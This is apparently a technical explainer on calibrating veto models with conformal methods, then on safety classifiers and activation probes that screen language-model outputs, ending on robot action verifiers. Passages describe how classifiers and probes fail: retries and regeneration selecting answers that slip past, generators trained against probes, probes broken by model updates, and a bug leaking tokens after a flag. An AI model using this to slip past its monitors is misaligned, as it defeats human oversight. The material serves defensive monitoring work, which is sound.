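A developer can check whether the loop is converging for a particular system by measuring the share of bad winners after every round, with the same n and the same amount of generator training each time. The share is measured separately on fresh proposals from the current generator and on saved proposals from earlier ones. If it falls on both, the loop is converging. If it falls on the fresh proposals but rises on the saved ones, the training data needs more old examples. If it has not fallen on either after about three rounds, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the veto model probably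 needs information it lacks, such as the text of the returns policy.

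## Setting the rejection threshold and rechecking it after changes

Retraining changes the veto model's scores, so the old rejection threshold no longer has a known error rate. The error rate also becomes unknown when only the generator changes.

Suppose 2 percent of the shop's drafts are bad, and a filter misses 5 percent of the bad drafts and blocks 10 percent of the good ones. Out of 100,000 drafts, it accepts 100 bad ones and 88,200 good ones, so about 0.11 percent of accepted drafts are bad. The shop then switches to a cheaper generator. With this generator, 10 percent of drafts are bad, and they read so smoothly that the filter misses 40 percent of them, while still blocking 10 percent of the good ones. Out of 100,000 drafts, it now accepts 4,000 bad ones and 81,000 good ones. About 4.7 percent of accepted drafts are bad, roughly 40 times the earlier share, even though the threshold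 hasn't changed.

Neither change alone would have done this. The error would be 0.6 percent with more bad drafts but the old miss rate, and 0.9 percent with the new miss rate but the old share of bad drafts.

A stated error rate can mean any of three things, and the methods below control different ones:

- The miss rate is the share of bad drafts that the filter accepts (5 percent at first).
- The false-accept rate is the share of all drafts that are both bad and accepted (0.1 percent).
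- The error among accepted answers is the share of those answers that are bad (0.11 percent).

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's scores into decisions with a chosen error rate, without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. To limit the miss rate to 5 percent, the shop does the following:

1. Collect 99 bad drafts that played no part in training the veto model. These are the calibration set.
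2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the 95th score and accept only drafts that score above it.

With n bad drafts and a target miss rate α, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

If nothing distinguishes the next bad draft from the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. The filter accepts it only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of acceptance is 5 percent. This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 drafts is equally likely. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that the argument uses no other property of the data. The guarantee therefore holds even for a poor veto model, though such a model's threshold will block many good drafts.

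With n bad drafts, the target miss rate cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1), as *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out. With 18 bad drafts, the filter could guarantee a 5 percent miss rate only by rejecting everything.

Researchers more often use conformal prediction to put a margin around a prediction. They measure a model's errors on calibration examples with known outcomes and use a quantile of those errors as the margin. If a reward model overrates 90 percent of the calibration drafts by at most 0.3, a new draft that scores 0.8 has about a 90 percent chance of having a true quality of at least 0.5.

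### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends the method to any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The false-accept rate qualifies, because a stricter filter never accepts more bad drafts. The calibration set now consists of n ordinary drafts, good and bad, and the shop picks the lowest threshold at which

(bad calibration drafts accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

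This is a special case of the formula in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026). The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the next draft is a false accept. With 999 labeled drafts and a target of 0.5 percent, the threshold can let through at most four bad drafts. With a target of 0.1 percent, the rate in the opening example, it can let through none, and 999 drafts is the smallest calibration set that would be enough.

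The shop cares most about the error rate among accepted answers, which can rise as the threshold gets stricter. Suppose again that one draft in 1,000 cites an invented clause and gets a top score, while all other bad drafts score low. If the filter accepts the top half of drafts, 0.2 percent of accepted answers are bad. If it accepts only the top 1 percent, 10 percent are bad. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that for losses of this kind the method can miss its target by almost any amount. The shop can instead control the false-accept rate and divide it by the share of drafts accepted. A false-accept rate of 0.1 percent with 88 percent of drafts accepted gives the 0.11 percent from the start.

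### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and new drafts, so a single deployment can exceed the target miss rate without violating the guarantee, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) explains. With 99 bad drafts in the calibration set and a 5 percent target, the true miss rate is above 5 percent for 44 percent of calibration sets and above about 8 percent for one in ten. A larger calibration set narrows this spread.

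A developer who needs assurance about one particular threshold can use a stronger guarantee, under which at most a share δ of calibration sets produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) studies such guarantees for verifiers of mathematical reasoning. The procedure counts the wrong answers above each candidate threshold and calculates the highest error rate consistent with that count. If all m accepted answers are correct, it can certify an error rate of at most α when (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ. With α and δ both at 10 percent, this takes 22 accepted answers for a single threshold fixed in advance, and 51 if the developer picks among 20 candidates.

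The procedure can satisfy this guarantee mostly by giving no threshold, since that never counts as a failure. In one of Balaji's simulations, it gave a threshold for only 0.4 percent of calibration sets, and 69 percent of those thresholds exceeded the target. The excess was usually small, around 4 to 12 percent of the target. Still, a developer should check how often a procedure gives a threshold before relying on one.

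### How selection and new generators break exchangeability

Suppose the shop calibrates its filter on randomly drawn bad drafts but uses it on the winner of best-of-16. When every draft for a question is bad, a random draft gets through 5 percent of the time, but the highest-scoring of sixteen gets through 56 percent of the time if the scores are independent, the same rate as with sixteen retries. The winner is more likely to hold a high rank than a low one because the system chose it for its high score.

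A new generator breaks exchangeability even without any selection. In the opening example, 40 percent of the new bad drafts score above the threshold, compared with 5 percent of the old ones. Neither the old calibration data nor a held-out test can reveal this. *Robust Validation* (2020) observes that randomly splitting one dataset enforces exchangeability artificially and so gives too favorable a picture of future performance.

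According to *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), the error rate after a change is at most the target plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. This bound helps little when the target is low. If the target is 0.1 percent, a distance of 5 percent still allows a false-accept rate of 5.1 percent. The distance between ordinary drafts and best-of-16 winners is 78 percent.

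Balaji measured the effect of selection on two 4-billion-parameter language models. He set the thresholds using ordinary answers to GSM8K math problems, then applied the filter to answers chosen by best-of-n selection. As n rose from 1 to 32, the error among accepted answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target in the worst of four cases. It ended at 1.25 and 1.12 times the target in two others, and stayed at about 0.7 times the target in the fourth, where selection steadily improved the answers.

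Changing the task did more damage. Balaji applied the math thresholds to other reasoning benchmarks across 72 combinations of model, benchmark and score. The error exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the new task was harder than the target allowed for, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. The error among accepted answers was typically 94 percent of the error from accepting everything, so the filter had almost no effect.

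Changing only the prompt template can push the error above its limit. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a template that asked the model to reason before answering raised the error to 20.3 percent, above the limit of 10 percent. Recalibrating the threshold on answers from the new template lowered the error to 6.7 percent. A more formal template barely changed the error, so the developer cannot tell from the size of an edit whether it matters.

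### Calibrating on selected proposals

The simplest way to correct for selection is to calibrate on winning drafts. The shop runs the whole best-of-16 procedure on fresh questions, labels the winners and sets the threshold from them. Winners for the calibration questions and winners for later questions are exchangeable as long as the mix of questions, the generator, the veto model and the number of drafts per question stay the same.

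This restores the guarantee, but the filter may then accept very little. When Balaji calibrated on the winners of best-of-32, the share of answers accepted, averaged over calibration sets, fell to 0.5 percent or less in three of the four cases. In the fourth, selection had improved the answers so much that the share rose from 9 to 22 percent. The calibration sets had only 74 and 122 problems. Larger sets would allow more acceptances, but a veto model that cannot tell good winners from bad will accept few drafts however many labels the shop collects.

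### Weighting by the density ratio

If the developer has labels only for old proposals, the importance weighting that can correct a reward model's training can also correct the threshold. Suppose the shop has 100 bad drafts from its old generator, of which 90 misread the returns policy and 10 cite an invented clause. The new generator's bad drafts are split evenly between these two errors. Each old draft's weight is its density ratio, which is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a misreading and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for an invented clause. The next draft also gets a weight, and the calculation assumes that this draft scores above the threshold.

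For a 10 percent miss rate, at most 10 percent of the total weight may lie above the threshold. If the next draft cites an invented clause, the total weight is 105, so the limit is 10.5. The new draft takes up 5 of this, and the remaining 5.5 is enough for nine old misreadings or one old invented clause. Without weights, nine old drafts of either kind could score above the threshold.

If the new draft alone has more than 10 percent of the total weight, no threshold satisfies the condition, and the filter has to reject the draft. With n calibration drafts, the method can handle a density ratio of at most about n × α/(1 − α), which is 11 for 100 drafts and a 10 percent target. Unequal weights reduce the information from the labels here too, so the 100 drafts provide about as much as 36 equally weighted ones.

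For best-of-n, the developer can calculate the weights from score percentiles, and no weight exceeds n. With sixteen drafts, guaranteeing a false-accept rate of 0.1 percent takes about 16,000 labeled ordinary drafts, whereas 999 labeled winners could give the same guarantee without weighting. Weighting is therefore mainly useful when the ordinary drafts are already labeled.

Weighting also assumes that a given draft is as likely to be bad as before, and that the old data contain every kind of draft the new generator writes. If the shop changes its returns policy, the old labels are wrong and no weights can correct them. The developer may also not know the ratios. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) prove that if a developer knows only an upper limit on the ratios, no procedure can reliably certify both a maximum error and a minimum acceptance rate for every shift within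 that limit, however much data it has.

### When the model chooses the cases it will be judged on

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a protein engineer who measures the brightness of some proteins, trains a model on the results, and uses the model to propose a brighter protein. The relation between a protein's sequence and its brightness is fixed, but the choice of the next protein depends on the training data. The paper calls this feedback covariate shift. A team that trains a reward model on labeled drafts and then uses its scores to select new drafts faces the same shift.

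Their method asks which brightness values are plausible for the new protein. For each possible value, it does the following:

1. Add the new protein, with that value, to the training data.
2. Leave out each protein in turn, retrain the model on the rest, and record its error on the one left out.
3. Weight each error by the probability that the retrained model would have led to that protein being proposed, divided by the protein's probability in the original sampling.
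4. Keep the value if the new protein's error is no higher than the 90 percent quantile of the weighted errors.

The kept values form an interval that contains the true brightness at least 90 percent of the time. In tests with 96 to 384 training proteins, the intervals did so 90 to about 92 percent of the time, so they were hardly wider than necessary. But with the strongest selection and little data, many covered the entire range of brightness in the dataset. In a second test, on proteins from the shell of a virus, the intervals again contained the true value about 90 percent of the time at every strength of selection. At the strongest setting, more than 17 percent of the intervals were infinite, compared with almost none at moderate settings.

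The retraining is unnecessary if the calibration data are not used to train the model. The model then does not depend on those data, so ordinary density-ratio weights are enough. This is a good reason for the shop to keep its calibration drafts out of the reward model's training set.

The problem returns when the shop repeatedly selects drafts, labels them and adds them to both sets. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that suitable weights exist for any such process. Calculating these weights exactly requires considering every order in which the data could have arrived, so they approximate them using the last few rounds. In protein design, their intervals kept the target coverage for all ten rounds, while the older methods lost it. In tests where a model chose which examples to have labeled, their intervals kept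 it for 70 rounds. Some of the intervals were again infinite.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later extension to policies and language models that sets how far the generator may move. The method starts with a generator that has an acceptable error rate and a newer one optimized for better results. It limits the newer generator's probability for any output to β times the old one's, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The result is close to the old generator when β is very small and approaches the newer one as β grows. The method starts with a very small β and raises it as long as the weighted error on the old generator's labeled outputs, plus an allowance for the worst possible next output, stays within the target.

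The error is then at most the target plus a term that grows with how much β would change if one calibration example were replaced. The theorem assumes exact weights, but the experiments only approximate them. The method also needs both generators' probabilities and a stable mix of prompts.

In one test, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for a simulated design problem. Without the limit, more than 80 percent of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept the infeasible share close to the chosen level. Tolerances above 60 percent slightly improved the best result found, but a shop could not accept error rates like these. The paper's medical question-answering experiment instead tested a threshold for removing doubtful claims from answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had already written, so there is still little evidence that the method can control a large language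 model's proposals.

### Auditing accepted outputs

All these guarantees rest on assumptions about future proposals, so the shop also has to check the answers it sends. Staff compare a random sample of accepted answers with the returns policy. If the error rate is r, the probability of finding no bad answers in n checks is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n. Finding no bad answers therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 3/n. With one bad answer in the sample, the limit is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

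Detecting a large increase in the error rate takes far fewer checks than confirming that the rate is low. To show that the error rate is below 0.11 percent, the shop needs about 2,650 checks without a bad answer, or 88 hours of work at two minutes each. After the change of generator, 63 checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad answer, compared with 7 percent at the old error rate. A shop that checks 20 answers a day would probably notice the change within about three days.

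The sample has to be random. Complaints are a poor substitute because a customer wrongly told she can get a refund may not complain until weeks later. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes a similar bias in calibration data for action filters, where the confirmed legitimate cases come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews or customers' confirmations. The shop should also check some rejected drafts, since accepted answers don't show how many good drafts the filter blocks.

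### Drift tests and what they miss

A drift test compares recent scores with those from calibration and needs no labels. A common one, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the share of old scores below each value with the share of new scores below it, and finds the largest gap. With 1,000 scores in each set, a gap of more than about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5 percent level.

In the opening example, the share of drafts accepted falls only from 88.3 to 85 percent. A test comparing two samples of 1,000 scores would probably miss this drop, unless the scores differ more away from the threshold. A test with 10,000 scores in each sample would detect it, but the lower acceptance rate could easily be mistaken for a sign that the filter has become stricter.

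A drift test cannot detect bad drafts that score like good ones. Suppose the filter cannot distinguish the new generator's bad drafts from its good ones at all. It then accepts 90 percent of both, and the scores look slightly better than before, although 10 percent of accepted answers are bad. More data would not help, because the scores contain no sign of the problem. The test can also raise an alarm over a harmless change in style, so it is best used to decide when to audit more.

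A developer who repeats an ordinary test every day will eventually get a false alarm. For monitoring, Prinster and colleagues recommend conformal martingales, which track the running total of a gambler who keeps betting that new scores will hold unusual ranks among the old ones. If the scores are exchangeable, the chance that this total ever reaches twenty times its starting value is at most 5 percent, however often the developer looks. But a martingale that uses only scores can miss the same problems as an ordinary test on those scores.

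### When to recalibrate

The shop should recalibrate after any of these events:

- a new generator, or a change to its training, prompt or sampling settings
- a change in the number of drafts, the selection rule or the retry limit
- a retrained veto model
- a new product line, language or group of customers
- an audit that finds more bad answers than the target allows

*ConformalGuard* describes how to update a veto model. The developer trains and validates the new version, freezes it, calibrates it on separate, fresh data, and only then deploys it. If someone adjusts the veto model after seeing the calibration results, those results no longer support the guarantee. Until the new threshold is ready, the shop can keep running the old generator and veto model together.

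Adaptive methods avoid separate recalibrations by adjusting the threshold slightly after each labeled outcome. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, reports that this cut violations of the target from 60 to 4 percent under gradual drift. When the system moved abruptly to a different dataset, both fixed and adaptive thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. These failures are hard to interpret because the update rule, as printed, lowers the threshold after too many errors, which would let more answers through. Adaptive methods also need a steady supply of labels, and an attacker who probes the filter can change tactics faster than labels arrive.

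### What to do with rejected proposals

A low error rate among accepted answers may require many rejections. Kotte gives a minimum that applies to any veto model, even a perfect one:

share rejected ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

Here μ is the share of all proposals that are bad and α is the target error among accepted ones. After the change of generator, the shop would have to reject at least 9.9 percent of drafts to return to an error of 0.11 percent, and more if its filter is imperfect. Before building a calibration set, the developer can estimate μ from a small labeled sample and check whether the system can still work with this many rejections.

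The fallback that takes the least work is to abstain, for example by telling the customer that the assistant cannot answer. The customer then goes without an answer, even though most of the rejected drafts would have been fine. In the opening example, the filter rejects 11.7 percent of drafts before the change, and 84 percent of those are good.

A safe default gives the customer something useful, such as a link to the returns policy. The developer needs to check in advance that it is safe in every situation where the system might use it. For robots, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) propose a sequence of fallbacks in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*. The robot first makes a braking movement verified beforehand, then tries to back up to a state where it had acceptable actions, then generates more candidate actions, and finally asks a person to take over. They want developers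 to report how often each step occurs, because a robot that stays safe only by repeatedly stopping is not useful.

A person can resolve cases that the other fallbacks leave open, but costs the most. If the shop gets 10,000 questions a day and drafts one answer to each, 1,170 rejected drafts go to staff, which is 39 hours of work at two minutes each. Most of these drafts are good, so staff may also start approving them without reading closely. A robot must also time its requests for help. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) note in *No Free Checker* that requests must come early enough to prevent the failure but not so often that they waste people's effort.

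The costs also determine when the system should stop answering altogether. Suppose a wrong answer costs the shop $50 and an answer from staff, who make no mistakes, costs $2. Staff are then cheaper whenever an accepted answer has more than a 4 percent chance of being wrong. Before the change of generator, automatic answers cost the shop about 6 cents each in errors. Afterward they cost $2.35 each, so the shop would do better to have staff answer every question until it has recalibrated the filter. If it does not have enough staff, it can send the default reply to the remaining customers. Lowering the threshold to shorten the queue would let through more bad answers.

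## Classifiers that screen a language model's outputs

A public chat assistant usually writes one answer to each message, and a classifier decides whether the user sees it. Almost all messages are harmless, so a classifier that wrongly blocks even 1 percent of answers affects far more people than it stops from doing harm. The classifier also checks every exchange, so running it makes every answer more expensive.

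### Three designs

A guard model is a separate language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are public examples. A guard model needs only text as input, so it can screen the outputs of any language model, but the developer has to pay to run a second model.

An exchange classifier reads the user's message together with the answer as the generator writes it. The answer "Yes, two at once is fine" is harmless if the user asked about charging headphones but dangerous if they asked about sleeping pills. A classifier that receives only the answer cannot tell these cases apart.

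Any system that screens text as it is being written must either hold the text back until the check is finished, which makes the user wait, or show it at once and risk displaying something harmful (*Predict, Don't React*, 2026). *SentGuard* compromises by checking each sentence while the generator writes the next and showing only checked sentences. According to *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), classifiers also judge partial answers less well than complete ones, so they tend to stop harmful answers late.

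A probe is a small classifier that reads the generator's activations, the internal numbers the generator computes for each token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter generator takes about 380,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. However, a probe only works with the generator whose activations it was trained on.

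### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes two versions of a system that screens users' messages with one classifier and the model's answers with another. The training data included synthetic examples and harmless text from contractors, but no conversations from real users. The first version, a prototype, refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the second version, the developers greatly expanded the list of harmless categories, reset the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and required 23.7 percent more computation.

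Those figures are for classifiers that cover only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader constitution, the same methods gave a false-refusal rate of about 1.7 percent. Refusal rates are therefore hard to compare between systems that block different topics.

To test the classifiers on unfamiliar inputs, the developers altered harmful requests in ways that the training data did not contain. The generator alone refused 14 percent of these requests, and the guarded system refused 95 percent. The output classifier did better on this set than on familiar data, but the paper gives two reasons why this result overstates how well it handles unfamiliar inputs. Although the requests were new, the answers it screened may not have been. Some alterations also made the generator write worse answers, which probably looked more suspicious.

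These tests judged complete answers. The developers then cut off each blocked answer where the output classifier would have stopped it, and found that 117 of 10,000 attempts had already produced harmful text. Including the 3.3 percent that neither classifier blocked, the system acted too late or not at all in about 4.5 percent of attempts.

The successor paper compares four systems. Determined users have found inputs that each system misjudges, and the last column shows how many serious failures paid testers found.

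| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Share of traffic refused | Serious failures per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

In the third system, the small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10 percent on to the larger one, which uses three times as much compute. If the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average total is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. In the fourth system, a probe that uses negligible compute replaces the small classifier and passes on 5.5 percent of exchanges, so the average total is 0.055 × 3, or about 0.17 units. The difference between these totals explains the eightfold reduction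 in compute.

The evidence for the fourth system's other advantages is weaker. Its failure rate is based on one failure in 198,000 queries, which is consistent with a true rate of about 0.1 to 28 per million. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the earlier paper, but the second and third systems refused slightly less than the fourth. The probe therefore saved computing without reducing refusals. These rates include correct refusals, but if one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the fourth system caught them all, 80 percent of its refusals would still be false.

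Training the probe was difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. If two answers open with the same harmless sentence and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score of the shared opening toward 50 percent. The researchers instead averaged scores over 16 tokens and gave the most weight in training to the positions with the highest scores, so the probe could rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

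On saved test exchanges, the probe alone nearly matched a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the probe's scores with the classifier's worked better than averaging the scores of two classifiers, because the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than a second classifier's did. Ensembles of reward models benefit in the same way when their members make different errors.

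The researchers cut these test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about longer conversations. The average input in the 2025 paper's sample of Claude.ai traffic was already about 19,300 tokens.

### Google DeepMind's probes and very long inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested much longer inputs in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes check what users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. They screen inputs instead of answers, but the length problem is the same. Nearly all of the 3,175 training examples were short, and only 41 were conversations with several turns. The long test prompts combined a request with large amounts of code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

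| Classifier | Ordinary short requests flagged | Ordinary long requests flagged | Harmful short requests missed | Harmful long requests missed | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
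| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages the scores of all tokens. If the 100 tokens of a request each score +5 and 900,000 tokens of code each score −1, the average is almost −1. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it still gives the request too little weight in a long input. The probe the researchers selected averages scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

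Using the highest of many scores also selects for errors, as best-of-n does. If each window of harmless code independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the probe would flag 59 percent of inputs with 900,000 windows. The selected probe avoided this, but another probe that used a maximum flagged 82 percent of ordinary long requests. A streaming classifier has the same weakness. One high score anywhere stops the answer, so long answers are more likely to be falsely refused.

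Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Neither approach helped much with conversations. The selected probe flagged 6.7 percent of harmless questions about computer security. The researchers accepted these errors because they had set the threshold mainly to avoid flagging ordinary traffic, where they counted a false flag ten times as heavily as a missed harmful request.

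Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by sending the 8 percent of inputs with middling scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending more than that raised the error. The error bars are wide, so the exact ranking of the better methods is uncertain.

### How guard models cope with new formats, languages and generators

Public guard models have to work with generators and products that their developers never saw, and a change of format can disable them. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on logs of AI agents using tools and on cases where the rules come from a written policy. They also retrained the smallest Qwen3Guard model on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten as a prompt, an answer, a conversation and agent logs. The table shows that model before and after retraining. F1 combines the share of the model's flags that are right with the share of unsafe cases that it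 flags, and a perfect score is 100.

| Test | F1 | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent logs (ATBench) | 9.8 → 66.4 | 49.2 → 7.9 |
| Written policies (PolicyGuardBench) | 4.3 → 64.8 | 41.4 → 10.0 |
| User-defined policies (DynaBench) | 56.7 → 74.9 | 39.5 → 5.9 |
| Ordinary prompts (ToxicChat) | 74.7 → 74.6 | 6.3 → 6.2 |
| Ordinary answers (BeaverTails) | 86.0 → 85.3 | 2.1 → 3.1 |

Before retraining, the results on ordinary prompts and answers gave no sign of the failure on agent logs. A larger Qwen3Guard model, with 4 billion parameters, also scored only about 8 on the first two tests. Specialized training did not carry over either, as PolicyGuard-4B scored 88 on written policies but 7 on agent logs. Every public guard model in the study had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one of the three unfamiliar formats.

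Retraining on varied formats clearly helped, with almost no loss of performance on the old formats. But the retrained model had seen other agent logs, so the first test was no longer entirely new to it. The added logs were also synthetic, and Pham and colleagues do not claim that the model can handle new subjects or tools.

Evidence is mixed on how well guard models work across languages. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark built around African languages, guard models of every family scored highest in English, so an English test overstates how well they work in other languages. *CREST* (2025) reports that its own guard model did nearly as well in languages it wasn't trained on as in those it was. Some of these untrained languages, including French, Italian and Portuguese, are closely related to widely used training languages, but others are less common. A shop whose customers start writing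 in Portuguese might not need a new classifier, but it should test its current one on Portuguese examples.

Changes in wording or in the generator can also affect a guard model's judgments. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models' scores can shift when an answer is paraphrased, and that small models are less consistent than large ones. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found them overconfident and less reliable on answers from some kinds of generator. Those models are now old, so the result doesn't predict how a new pairing of generator and guard model will perform, but it is a reason to test the pairing.

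### When the scores give no room for a threshold

A guard model can classify accurately and still report misleading confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts the errors that a guard model makes with more than 90 percent confidence. A system that escalates only the cases its guard model is unsure about would never catch these errors. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate models the paper compared, but their confidence was less reliable than that of the paper's own model.

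Guard models that reason before giving a verdict can also leave a developer with almost no intermediate thresholds to choose from. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), which covers guard models for text and images, reports that 99.8 percent of one such model's scores were practically 0 or 1. With false flags limited to 1 percent, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches. A guard model that gave only a label had a calibration error of 4.3 percent, which a one-parameter adjustment reduced to 1.5 percent. A developer should therefore check the distribution of scores before choosing a guard model, because the threshold methods in the previous section need scores that vary.

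### Where the selection pressure comes from

The language model in a chat system usually does not tailor its answers to pass the classifier. If the classifier passes 99.95 percent of answers and the system regenerates the rest, each accepted answer becomes only 1.0005 times as common. The classifier therefore barely changes which answers users see, averaged over all traffic.

A classifier can select strongly among the answers to a single prompt. If it blocks 95 percent of them and the system keeps regenerating until one passes, users see the other 5 percent 20 times as often as they would without regeneration. A strict limit on regeneration prevents this.

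Users who try again create the same pressure, so the earlier calculation for retries applies to everything a user sends rather than to a single message. The developer can count blocked attempts per account and restrict accounts with many. Kramár and colleagues also prefer fixed thresholds to randomized ones, because a user could repeat a query until a random threshold let it through.

The third source of pressure is training the generator against the classifier. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained language models against probes that detect toxic text. With preference training, toxicity remained easier for probes to detect than after training against an external classifier. Retraining the probes from scratch afterward restored high accuracy, and training against several probes at once added little. The study is exploratory and covers only toxicity,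 but it suggests planning to train a new probe after such training.

### Why an update can break a probe

A guard model still takes ordinary text as input after the generator changes, but a probe depends on the generator's internal activations, whose meaning may have changed. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, froze the probes, and measured their AUC after 12 kinds of model update. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one.

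Quantization, which stores the generator's weights with less precision, did little damage to the probes. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in only about 2 percent of cases. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43 to 54 percent of cases. In about one case in seven, it ended below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. AUC fell most for probes that detect personal information and least for those that detect refusals. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), however, fine-tuning another small model lowered probes' AUC by about 8 to 10 points on the same set of prompts that Duan had used for refusals, so developers should not count on that ranking.

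AUC can also greatly understate the damage. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median AUC fell by only 0.024 across all updates, but recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. In a small additional test, probes that read answers lost more AUC than probes that read prompts (0.082 compared with 0.030), which suggests that updates may harm output screening more than prompt screening.

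The generator usually still represented the distinction, but in a different direction of its activation space. Retraining the probes recovered 98 percent of the lost AUC in the median case. A developer can also repair the old probe without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new generators, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and giving the probe the converted activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC or rose above 0.70. The method requires a working copy of the old generator, and Duan did not test it on a switch to an entirely new model, where training a new probe is safer.

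### What to recheck at each model release

- **The probe.** Retrain or realign it for the new weights, then compare its recall with the old probe's at the false-refusal rate the system actually uses.
- **What the first stage lets through.** A second classifier cannot catch exchanges it never receives. If a probe passes on 98 percent of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 95 percent of those, the system catches 93 percent. If the probe's share drops to 80 percent, the system catches 76 percent, while refusals and costs fall and everything looks better. Sending a random sample of the other exchanges to the second stage reveals such a drop.
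- **Refusals and cost on real traffic.** Run the classifier on live exchanges without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did for a month with its fourth system. When the second stage accounts for nearly all of the cost, a rise in escalations from 5.5 to 11 percent doubles it.
- **The threshold.** Set it again on the new generator's answers.
- **Performance on each kind of input.** Keep separate test sets for every language, long inputs, conversations, agent logs, harmless questions on sensitive topics and past failures. *Constitutional Classifiers* recommends such tests because a new version can be better overall and much worse on one kind of input. For the harmless questions, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) offers a useful model, since its rules list legitimate uses such as journalism and victim support alongside the harmful ones.
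- **Answers from a generator trained against the classifier.** Have people, or a judge that played no part in the training, label a sample of the answers that the classifier passes.
- **The whole system, with human testers.** During Anthropic's 2025 tests, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. No test of the classifier alone would have found it.

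## Selecting robot actions with an imperfect verifier

Many robots that follow written instructions run a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs a short sequence of movements. Most of these models have some randomness, so the system can sample several sequences for the same moment and choose among them by best-of-n, using a veto model that roboticists call a verifier. The robot repeats this at least once a second, so one task can involve dozens of selections, and each selection changes the situation the robot faces at the next one.

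### Two working systems

Zhang and Shah (2026) describe a system called VERITAS in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*. At the start of a task, a vision-language model marks the path the gripper should follow as a line of points on the camera image. At each decision, the generator samples five action sequences, and the robot executes the one whose gripper path stays closest to the line. Scoring takes less than a millisecond because the vision-language model runs only at the start.

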